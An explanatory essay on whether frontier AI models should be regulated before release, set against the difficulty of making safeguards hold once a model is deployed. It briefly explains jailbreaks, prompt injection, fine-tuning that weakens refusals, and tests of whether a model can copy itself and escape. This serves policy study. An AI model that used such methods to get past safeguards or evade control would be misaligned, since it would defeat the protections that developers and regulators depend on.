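# The deployment-safety problem as an argument for regulating frontier AI models before release

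## Safeguards on released models and the kinds of rule at issue

The deployment safety problem is the claim that once people outside the company can use one of the most capable artificial intelligence models, it is difficult to prevent the model from causing harm, and the difficulty keeps changing as users find new ways around the company's precautions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named the problem and gave it as one of three reasons for governments to regulate these models. The other two were that a model may have dangerous abilities nobody has noticed and that models spread quickly. The dispute that followed is largely about timing. If safeguards sometimes fail, the law could block the release of a risky model, or it could wait and act against the people who use the model to do harm and the companies that let them.

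The paper concerns frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The authors did not think that the models of mid-2023 had such capabilities. They defined the category by possible capabilities so that it would cover new models before anyone knew whether they were dangerous. As a rough marker they suggested the amount of computation used to train a model, and mentioned 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than any developer had used up to then.

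Release, or deployment, means making a model available to outside users. Internal use means the developer runs its own model, in research or testing, before release or without releasing it. The distinction is blurry in practice because developers often give hired testers access to a model and use it in-house well before the public sees it.

### The setting in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023 after more than six months of testing and adjustment. On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, together with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the session by playing a clone of his own voice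 reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman (2023) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that nobody had heard of ChatGPT six months earlier. *Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim. Markus Anderljung, the lead author and head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that ChatGPT had made people take AI more seriously than he had expected and had pushed Google and Microsoft into fierce competition.

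### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model, so how the model reaches its users largely determines what the developer can do later.

In 2023, most people who used frontier models did so through an app. When a user typed into ChatGPT, OpenAI's computers ran the model and sent back the answer. Businesses could instead pay for an application programming interface (API), which let their own software send requests to the developer's computers. An API puts another company between the developer and the user, but it does not move the weights. OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful models within the company and its partner Microsoft.

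With either kind of hosted access, the developer can retrain the model, tighten a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew its original GPT-3 base models for commercial reasons, announcing in July 2023 that it would turn them off the following January.

When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can ask websites to stop offering the file, but it cannot revoke existing copies and by default does not see how people use them. If users run the model on a commercial hosting platform, the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host. Restricting who can download the weights can also fail. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers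 who applied for them, but within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the file on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

Releases come in more varieties than these. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. For much of what people call open-source AI, the developer publishes the weights but not the training data. A developer can also release one model in two ways at once. Stability AI, for example, offered its image generator Stable Diffusion both through a web application and as a direct download (*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, 2023). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts models along a similar scale, with Anthropic's Claude 4 under API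 access and OpenAI's GPT-5 one step more open, because outside developers can also adapt it. But for anything the developer or a government might want to do after release, what matters is whether the weights have left the developer's control.

### Five safeguards

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to try to stop misuse of a released model. Developers use several together, and each acts at a different point.

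A usage policy is a set of written rules for customers. OpenAI's 2023 policy prohibited using its models for violent content, malware, fraud and high-volume political campaigning, among other things. Such a policy gives the company grounds to act against an account but does not itself block any use. Meta also published a use policy for its downloadable model Llama 2, but a developer has few ways to enforce such terms on copies it cannot monitor.

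Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the process. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-4 to produce answers that scored well. A classifier also graded answers against a written rubric, rewarding GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, because an early version had been refusing innocent questions. The trained behavior is stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy of a model keeps its refusals until somebody trains them out.

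Filters, also called classifiers, are separate models that check prompts and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models use one for free. The company Inworld used it to keep its AI characters appropriate for their audiences, according to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*. A filter is not part of the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out.

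Monitoring follows accounts over time. At OpenAI in 2023, automated systems flagged content that might break the rules, human reviewers checked that the systems were working, and repeat offenders could expect a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. As an example, Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a single tweet about an election may be unobjectionable, but the company can notice someone generating a great many.

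Some safeguards limit fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. For example, a business can train a chatbot on sample German conversations so that it reliably replies in German when a customer asks. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, which opened the company's mid-range model to fine-tuning in August 2023, prices a small job at $2.40. The same announcement reports that a tuned version matched GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks in early tests. Fine-tuning can strengthen a model's skills, but it can also weaken its refusals. A developer that hosts its model can decline to offer fine-tuning or can inspect the examples first. OpenAI screened customers' training files with its moderation filter and a checker built on GPT-4. A developer can do neither for weights that someone has downloaded.

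### Jailbreaks and marginal risk

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a museum instructs its chatbot for a children's treasure hunt never to reveal where the treasure is. A child asks for a poem about the museum in which the first letters of the lines spell out the hiding place, and the chatbot writes it. The child got around the instruction with a request the museum had not foreseen. A universal jailbreak is a single form of words that works on many different forbidden requests. Anderljung and colleagues also describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email in the inbox of an AI assistant. The person using the assistant may be innocent.

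OpenAI acknowledged at GPT-4's launch that its training had not fully solved jailbreaks. How much a given failure matters depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. As a trivial example, a chatbot that reveals the murderer in a famous 1930s detective novel adds almost no harm, because a web search gives the name in seconds. A chatbot that could work out the murderer in this month's bestseller from the opening chapters would add much more.

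The estimated risk of releasing a model depends on what the model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues, writing about models with downloadable weights, measured the added, or marginal, risk against closed models and older technology such as web search. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and biological weapons, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the same comparison and says that most evaluations still do not make it systematically. A model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but very little compared with a rival model released a month earlier, so people who disagree about a release are sometimes only using different baselines.

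### Three strengths of rule before release

In debates about AI, regulation "before release" can mean three quite different things. All three can be illustrated with an imaginary developer whose own tests show that one jailbreak attempt in twenty gets past the safeguards on its new model.

Under a testing or disclosure duty, the developer must run the tests and publish the results or report them to the government. It may report "one in twenty" and still release the model the same day, because nobody has the power to block the release. Blumenthal's opening proposal at the Senate hearing was of this type. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, with scorecards and "nutrition labels" so that firms would compete on safety. Anderljung and colleagues compared mandatory disclosure with the annual and quarterly reports that American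 companies file under the securities law of 1934.

A standard that the developer must meet before release adds a pass mark. If the law sets the limit at one in a hundred, our developer has to improve its safeguards or hold the model back, but no official has to approve the release. The developer judges whether it complies, perhaps with an outside auditor. If a regulator later finds that it did not comply, the regulator can name it publicly, fine it or, for the worst breaches, bar it from the market. Altman asked the senators for "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Tests of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm are called dangerous capability evaluations. They measure the model's abilities, while the one-in-twenty figure measures its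 safeguards. A legal standard could set a limit on either.

Under a permission rule, usually a licence, a regulator decides whether a model may be released. The developer submits its evidence and waits, and releasing the model without consent is an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless. Marcus wanted a safety review like the US Food and Drug Administration's, which would require a company to show that benefits outweigh harms before releasing a product to a hundred million people. Senator Lindsey Graham drew a comparison with nuclear power stations, which nobody may build without a licence. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a licence to release a model and, possibly, another to develop one. The development licence would cover internal use and could require protection against theft. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and was possibly excessive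 for the models of the time. Altman took much the same position at the hearing.

A pre-release gate here means a mandatory standard or a required permission, the second and third strengths of rule. A disclosure duty is not a gate, even if complying with it is expensive. Discussion in 2023 tended to blur this distinction. Altman's written testimony, for example, asked for "licensing or registration requirements", although registration only informs the government, whereas a licence requires its consent. Mandatory standards cause a different confusion, because the obligation applies before release but the penalty usually comes afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues accordingly described enforcement by a supervisory authority as after the fact, and reserved "anticipatory" and "preventative" for licences.

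Montgomery's proposal does not fit on this scale because IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and not the underlying technology. A company putting AI to a high-risk use would have to assess its impact and attest to having done so. Such a rule can apply before a use begins without placing any condition on the release of the underlying model.

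### Enforcement after release

Post-release enforcement covers all legal action after a model is released. If a regime relies on this alone, the hypothetical developer can release its model without submitting a report or passing a test, and it faces legal action only if something goes wrong.

Liability is the most familiar form. Graham told Altman that a person who falls from a defective ladder can sue the maker, and asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI. Altman replied that this was beyond his legal expertise, but agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. A regulator may also have the power to fine a developer, order it to restrict or withdraw a model, or revoke its licence. One statute can combine these powers with review before release. Marcus asked for both, including an agency that would monitor products already in use and have authority "to call things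 back". An emergency order is a narrower power that lets a government suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent and severe risk.

The route of release affects these measures differently. An order to withdraw a hosted model goes to the company whose computers run it. For downloaded weights, the same order can stop the developer from distributing more copies but does not affect those already on people's machines. Prosecuting a person who misused the model does not depend on the developer's control of the weights, but the police have to find that person, and the developer has no account record of how a private copy is used.

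## The case for approval before release

Anderljung and colleagues gave the deployment safety problem only three paragraphs, one for each of their reasons for doubting safeguards. Those paragraphs do not mention licences or bans. To justify a rule that blocks releases, a government also has to accept several other claims, which Anderljung and colleagues either supported elsewhere in the paper or assumed.

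### Why the authors distrusted safeguards

Their first reason was that nobody knew how to control a powerful model's behavior reliably, which they called "a largely unsolved technical problem". Developers have trouble stating precisely what a trained model should do in every situation, and more trouble making sure that the model does it. The problem applies to accidents as much as to misuse, since a model can go wrong even when its user means no harm.

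Safeguards can also fail under deliberate attack. Refusal training and similar methods can work well, according to the paper, but hostile users had got around them "in some cases", for example with jailbreaks and prompt injection. The paper gave no failure rate, acknowledged that researchers were making progress, and concluded only that it was unclear whether developers would be able to prevent misuse reliably in new situations. This description would fit a safeguard that stopped 999 attempts in a thousand or one that stopped half.

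The remaining reason is that a harmful request and a harmless one can look identical. A propagandist and a company's communications office may ask for the same copywriting. An altered photograph may be harassment or an art project to which the subject agreed. Better training cannot fix this, because the model often has no information about who is asking or why. A developer that refuses everyone loses its honest users too, a problem the paper calls the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Checking customers' identities would help, and the paper recommends it for some models.

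*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* discusses fine-tuning under the unexpected capabilities problem, together with other changes that make a released model more capable, such as prompts that tell it to reason step by step, access to search engines and calculators, and software that other companies build around it. The paper compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. A jailbreak gives a user an ability that the developer tried to block, whereas one of these enhancements may create an ability that the developer never tested for. The paper points out that this makes deployment safety harder, because safeguards have to cover dangers that nobody has listed yet. A developer might build a good filter for questions about nerve agents but have no safeguard in place when customers connect the model to hacking tools and find that it uses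 them well.

### Four premises

The authors did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but a rule that blocks release needs something like these four premises:

1. Coming models may enable severe harm.
2. Developers cannot rely on safeguards to prevent that harm after release.
3. Remedies that come after the harm would be insufficient.
4. Testing before release can tell which models are safe enough.

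Together, the premises support requiring approval before release. Successful jailbreaks, however many researchers collect, are evidence only for premise 2. If the imaginary developer's safeguards fail one time in twenty, but the worst its model can do is write abusive poems, the failures are a nuisance and premise 1 is false. If the model helps with card fraud, the police and the courts may be able to cope, which puts premise 3 in doubt. And if no test can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, a regulator has no sound basis for refusing a release.

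"Frontier AI Regulation" gives some evidence that coming models may enable severe harm, but it is cautious about the claim. It cites researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that they expected to be at least as deadly. The paper's definition of frontier models excludes narrow systems like that one, however. The paper also cites forecasters who had underestimated progress on standard tests. It does not claim that the general-purpose models of 2023 were dangerous enough to enable severe harm, but it considers it prudent to assume that the next generation could be.

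The paper's claim about remedies is part of a definition. Its appendix on how a law might define dangerous capabilities limits regulation to models that could cause harms so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient". The claim is therefore true of every model the law would cover, but the definition leaves open which models those are. The paper also notes that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are harder to regulate than companies. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, gives a fuller reason, arguing that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe. The threat of a ruinous lawsuit may still make a developer careful in advance, so the claim that remedies are insufficient is strongest where the damage would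 exceed everything the company owns, or where the company does not see it coming.

Premise 4 is the weakest in the paper because of the unexpected capabilities problem. If dangerous abilities can go unnoticed during testing, passing a test is limited evidence of safety. The paper acknowledges that methods for evaluating frontier models were at an early stage, and it describes testing a general-purpose model for everything it might do as nearly impossible. It therefore proposes making every release provisional. The developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months, and again before any large update, and would keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice. This scheme needs only a weaker premise, that tests catch enough dangerous models to be worth the cost and delay. That premise is easier to defend, though the paper has little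 evidence for it.

### From assessed risk to a release decision

The authors sketched a protocol that connects testing with release through four levels of risk. They meant it as an example and expected a real protocol to need more detail.

| Result of the risk assessment | The authors' example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm is extremely unlikely, even if users improve the model substantially | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Release, with no extra restrictions from frontier AI rules |
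| Testers found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain | An assistant that reads and synthesizes scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release with careful monitoring and limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties; after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move up a row |
| Testers found some severe risks, but some uses are safe | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also, without strong safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape them | Release only with the best available safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, banned applications and strict monitoring |
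| Testers found severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a new pathogen able to cause a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself | No release; the developer protects the model from theft and considers deleting it |

All four examples come from biology, although the authors also worried about cyberattacks, disinformation and models that evade human control. They meant the scale to measure only marginal risk.

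The deployment safety problem matters most at the boundary between the last two rows. The vaccine assistant may be sold because of its safeguards, but the argument for regulation starts from the claim that safeguards are unreliable. A regulator who believes that identity checks and monitoring will stop the pathogen questions would allow its release, while one who believes that some jailbreak will always get through would consider it too dangerous. The proposal sensibly includes rigorous tests of the safeguards themselves, but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. One in twenty seems far too high for pathogens. Whether one in ten thousand would be low enough depends on how many people try, how many attempts each of them gets, and how much the answer would help them.

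The second row is more lenient than it may look. It lets a model with inconclusive test results go on sale under observation, whereas a drug company with inconclusive trials would ordinarily have to run more of them.

The idea of graded levels persists in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that would have American agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months and attach required safeguards to each level. The scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control's biosafety levels. The agencies would check it against real incidents, which would hardly have been possible in 2023.

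### Supervision or a licence

A protocol needs somebody to enforce it, and "Frontier AI Regulation" describes two routes without choosing between them. One is supervision, in which the authority that punishes breaches of the standards might also demand documents, inspect sites and order audits, and companies might have to report serious accidents. The paper's example of conduct bad enough for exclusion from the market is a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causing billions of dollars of damage, while ignoring explicit instructions from the regulator. In this example, the regulator excludes the company only after the damage has occurred.

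Under licensing, the developer would have to show that it met the standards before a wide release, and keep meeting them to keep the licence. If remedies after the harm are insufficient, licensing is the better fit. The authors still reserved it for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and listed what a government would need first, including agreed standards, evaluation methods that put those standards into practice, and expert staff. They worried that hasty rules would lock in poor practices, that compliance costs would slow safety research, and that licences would strengthen the companies that already held them. They also saw a risk that officials would abuse a power to block models for "narrow political interests".

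The paper recommends that governments start developing standards and gathering information at once, and consider licences if models become dangerous enough. It does not argue for holding back GPT-4 or any other model of its time.

### The advocates' case at its strongest

Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research institute RAND, wanted a licensing regime that covered computing power as well as models. Anderljung and colleagues quote his view that the government should be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world", and should demand guarantees of security before anyone deploys them. Altman's proposals to the Senate included independent audits by experts "not just from the company or the agency" who could say whether a model met stated safety thresholds (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*).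 The public seemed receptive. In a January 2022 poll, before ChatGPT existed, 52 percent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and in a later survey 70 percent did.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, accepted that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy" and that even leading developers found safety problems after release. He saw this as a reason to require evaluations more often, during training, before release, and continuously afterwards as a condition of keeping the licence. He worried that a regulator would fall behind if it could not react quickly to breakthroughs, and thought speed might matter more than anything else about the agency.

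A regulator could do a good deal between approving a model and refusing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes "release gate regulation", under which officials would review tests by independent bodies and could ask the developer to run more tests, strengthen its safeguards or train the model further, with refusal as the last resort. This fits the deployment safety problem fairly well, since developers can at least reduce many of the weaknesses that testers find before release.

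The most forceful argument for approval before release is that governments usually regulate after a disaster, and recovery from some AI disasters might be impossible. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) note that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and that Congress reformed financial regulation only after the unemployment caused by the 2008 crisis had peaked. Countries recovered from those disasters and learned from them. Mark and Scher doubt that anyone could recover from an AI system that surpasses general human intelligence and pursues its own aims. Their chief concern is loss of control, and the same reasoning covers misuse only if it could be comparably destructive. They expect US approval rules to survive a free-speech challenge. They worry more that Congress would have to pass a new law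 first, and that an agency's ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for AI.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Many of these proposals borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell it. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator demands more proof than the firm would want for itself, so the firm runs more tests. A drug company also makes most of its profit from its newest products, so it needs the regulator's good opinion year after year.

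Advocates of approval before release emphasize the incentives it creates. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), large technology companies can budget for fines, but a drug company that fails to win approval cannot sell the drug. The report also cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. If AI is similar, governments should not wait for good tests before requiring approval, because the requirement would lead companies to develop them.

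The history that Carpenter and Ezell tell only partly supports this. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect products on the market and remove them, but not veto new medicines. Review before sale came in the 1930s, after specific crises, and proof that a drug worked became mandatory in 1962. Each step also depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research that regulators had not brought about. The veto came decades before modern trial methods were complete, which helps the advocates' case. But it followed some thirty years of weaker regulation, and the whole development took most of a century.

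Drug approval also relies on conditions that are easy to overlook. The product is an identifiable molecule. The regulator knows which firms are developing drugs and can see that they are running trials. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely. Carpenter and Ezell examined such conditions and found that frontier AI meets some of them poorly.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so data from thousands of patients all describe the same product. An AI model, however, changes when customers fine-tune it or build software around it, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs a new approval. It is also hard to name the category of models to regulate. When Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop discussed their study of FDA-style oversight in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, Stein explained that they had written about "foundation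 models" because the frontier is always moving and so is hard to define.

Carpenter and Ezell considered measurement perhaps the biggest obstacle. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver and how to detect the damage, which happens often enough in trials for statisticians to estimate the risk. Nobody has comparable indicators for an AI-assisted catastrophe. Testers can attack a model themselves, as bank supervisors test banks against imagined crises, but they will mostly try attacks they have already thought of. Supervisors ran such tests before 2008, but their scenarios did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

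The deployment safety problem adds a further difficulty, one that drug regulators do not face in quite the same way. A good drug trial gives a fair idea of how often liver damage will occur after approval, because the damage follows from chemistry, whereas a jailbreak comes from a person who is trying to defeat the safeguard and can copy whatever has worked for others. The failure rate a regulator sees before release only reflects how often the company's hired attackers succeeded in the weeks they worked. The stronger the case that attackers keep adapting, the less a single test before release can establish, and the more approval has to depend on what happens afterwards.

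Drug regulation is also weak at ensuring follow-up after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the medicines that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Once a product is on sale, the regulator can no longer threaten to withhold approval, which is its most persuasive threat. A protocol that releases models of uncertain safety and monitors them for a year could face the same problem.

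AI meets some of the conditions for approval regulation better than others. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice an undeclared project, and if the cost keeps rising, there may be few developers to supervise. The FDA deals with a roughly similar industry of a few large firms in any one area of medicine. Carpenter and Ezell stressed that they had not shown approval to be impossible for AI. They expected regulators to learn from lighter rules first, but admitted that the worst harm might come while regulators were still learning.

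Aircraft regulation offers a slightly different comparison. Mark and Scher explain that the FAA approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, and separately approves the manufacture of duplicates. The design approval resembles a review of a model together with its safeguards. The manufacturing approval would be nearly redundant for models, because computers copy them exactly. Aircraft safety is mostly about preventing accidents, but a model's certificate would also have to cover users who deliberately try to defeat its safeguards.

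Salvador had read Carpenter and Ezell when he wrote *Certified Safe* (2024), and he still recommended that governments seriously consider approval for frontier AI. He did not claim that they could start immediately. He made three recommendations urgent priorities and wanted governments to pursue four more seriously before applying approval rules to frontier models. His view on timing is therefore fairly close to Carpenter and Ezell's, although they hoped that lighter rules would create the right conditions, while he wanted governments to create them deliberately.

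The strongest objection concerns cost. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues that delaying a frontier model could cost more than delaying a treatment for a disease, because a general-purpose model can speed up work across the whole economy. Large companies can also afford lawyers and delays, while startups and university laboratories often cannot. Reviewing only a handful of the most expensive models, as Anderljung and colleagues intended, would partly answer the concern about smaller organizations but strengthen the concern about delay, because those are the models whose delay would cost most. The burden also depends on how long the review takes. Drug trials last for years, and a one-month review of a model would be a much smaller burden, if a month were long enough to learn anything.

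### Safety cases

Much of the difficulty so far comes from asking a regulator to write a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. A safety case instead requires the developer to show that its model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people in industries such as energy and transport to doubt that following design rules made a plant safe. Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical sites and railways now commonly have to approve a safety case before licensing a facility.

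A safety case has four parts. The scope states what the system is and who will be able to use it. The objectives define "safe enough", and one illustration sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside testers who attack the system, and the argument connects this evidence to the objectives. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. This is stricter than the 2023 protocol, under which a model with inconclusive results could still go on sale.

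In the safety case sketched for a 2024 model, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer lists dangerous abilities, sets a limit for each with the help of experts, and shows that the model falls short of these limits. It leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and in the surrounding software, and for additional training that uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the initial training. Once users' improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. The margin thus explicitly allows for fine-tuning and better tools, two concerns raised in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

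A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability does not need reliable safeguards. If the model cannot help make a weapon, it does not matter whether a jailbreak works. Once a model has the ability, the developer must instead argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use the ability to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. Because of this deployment safety problem, developers will find it hardest to write a convincing safety case for models dangerous enough to need approval before release.

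Critics in other industries have warned that safety cases give false assurance, because they are hard to write well and their flaws are hard to spot. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do. Safety cases also do not require a system of approval before release. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by collecting them without any power to block a release, or use them afterwards to judge whether a developer had been negligent.

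### A gate without a standard

In 2026 the United States came close to requiring approval before release. Anthropic's model Mythos had raised fears about cyberattacks, and in May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the government was studying a process that would let models out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted (CSIS, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*), and the order that President Trump signed in June set up voluntary testing. Hatheway had already objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences is not oversight. She also doubted that the review would be independent, because most people able to judge frontier models work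 for the companies that make them.

Within weeks, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and its newer model Fable, and Anthropic found the restrictions so hard to apply that it shut the models down. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, concluded that the country now had a de facto approval system worse than the FDA's. He opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but he pointed out that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staff member, suggests that the officials did not know either, and predicts that they would refuse every request for a general release until they had a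 standard.

Fable returned to the market with new guardrails after private negotiations. The episode is poor evidence against the kind of approval system that Anderljung and colleagues described, since they had asked for agreed standards and expert staff first. It is better evidence for those preconditions and for premise 4. A government that cannot tell which models are safe enough can still block a release, but it has no principled way to decide when to lift the block.

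Calls for a formal approval requirement continued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA with the legal power to block unsafe models. In October, *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wanted an approval system like the FDA's. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a more gradual plan, published in July by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Under this plan, a government-backed, industry-funded standards body would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. At first, companies would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Within a day the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had expressed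 support, although Elon Musk of xAI called the plan only a good starting point for discussion.

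## The case for enforcing rules after release

Critics of approval before release seldom defend the safeguards, and some trust them even less than Anderljung and colleagues did. They argue that if nobody can build a general-purpose model that resists misuse, a law requiring such resistance before release could block models forever. These critics would rather have governments address harm where it happens, by punishing offenders, holding careless companies liable, and strengthening the defenses that offenders have to get past.

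### Why the setting matters

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a full version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email itself is an ordinary message that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal never shows the model, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

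The phisher does not need a jailbreak, because the request breaks no rule. Anderljung and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty and counted it among the reasons for regulating release. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason to doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety by examining the model alone. They accept one of the four premises behind approval, that safeguards are unreliable, but reject another, that testers can tell which models are safe enough. They argue that testers who ask whether people can misuse a model will always find that they can.

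A model trained to refuse every request for a false statement could still help produce disinformation, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the slant himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cited research on social media which found that true but misleading stories increased reluctance to take vaccines 50 times as much as false ones did. On biological weapons, they argued that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting the materials, keeping cultures alive without infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology.

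Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way do not help. There may be more exceptions than Narayanan and Kapoor list. In a footnote, they accept that refusing all nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers because few honest users lose much, even though a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented. The same argument could apply to requests to make a specific virus evade vaccines, since very few people have a good reason to ask and those who do could apply for special access.

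Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), a Stanford-led group, make a related criticism of the rules themselves in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They use the term "regulatory mismatch" for a rule that is poorly suited to the harm it is meant to prevent. They recall that when Craig Venter announced a life form with a computer-designed genome in 2010, commentators feared that amateurs would create plagues at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. In 2023, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) caused similar alarm. Students without scientific training had needed only an hour with chatbots to get the names of four possible pandemic pathogens and an explanation of how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia.

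That comparison measures marginal risk, and such measurements go out of date. Early in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly available models added little risk in one part of cybersecurity, the automated search for software flaws. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic claimed one of its newest models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is accurate, conditions have changed greatly since the low estimate was made.

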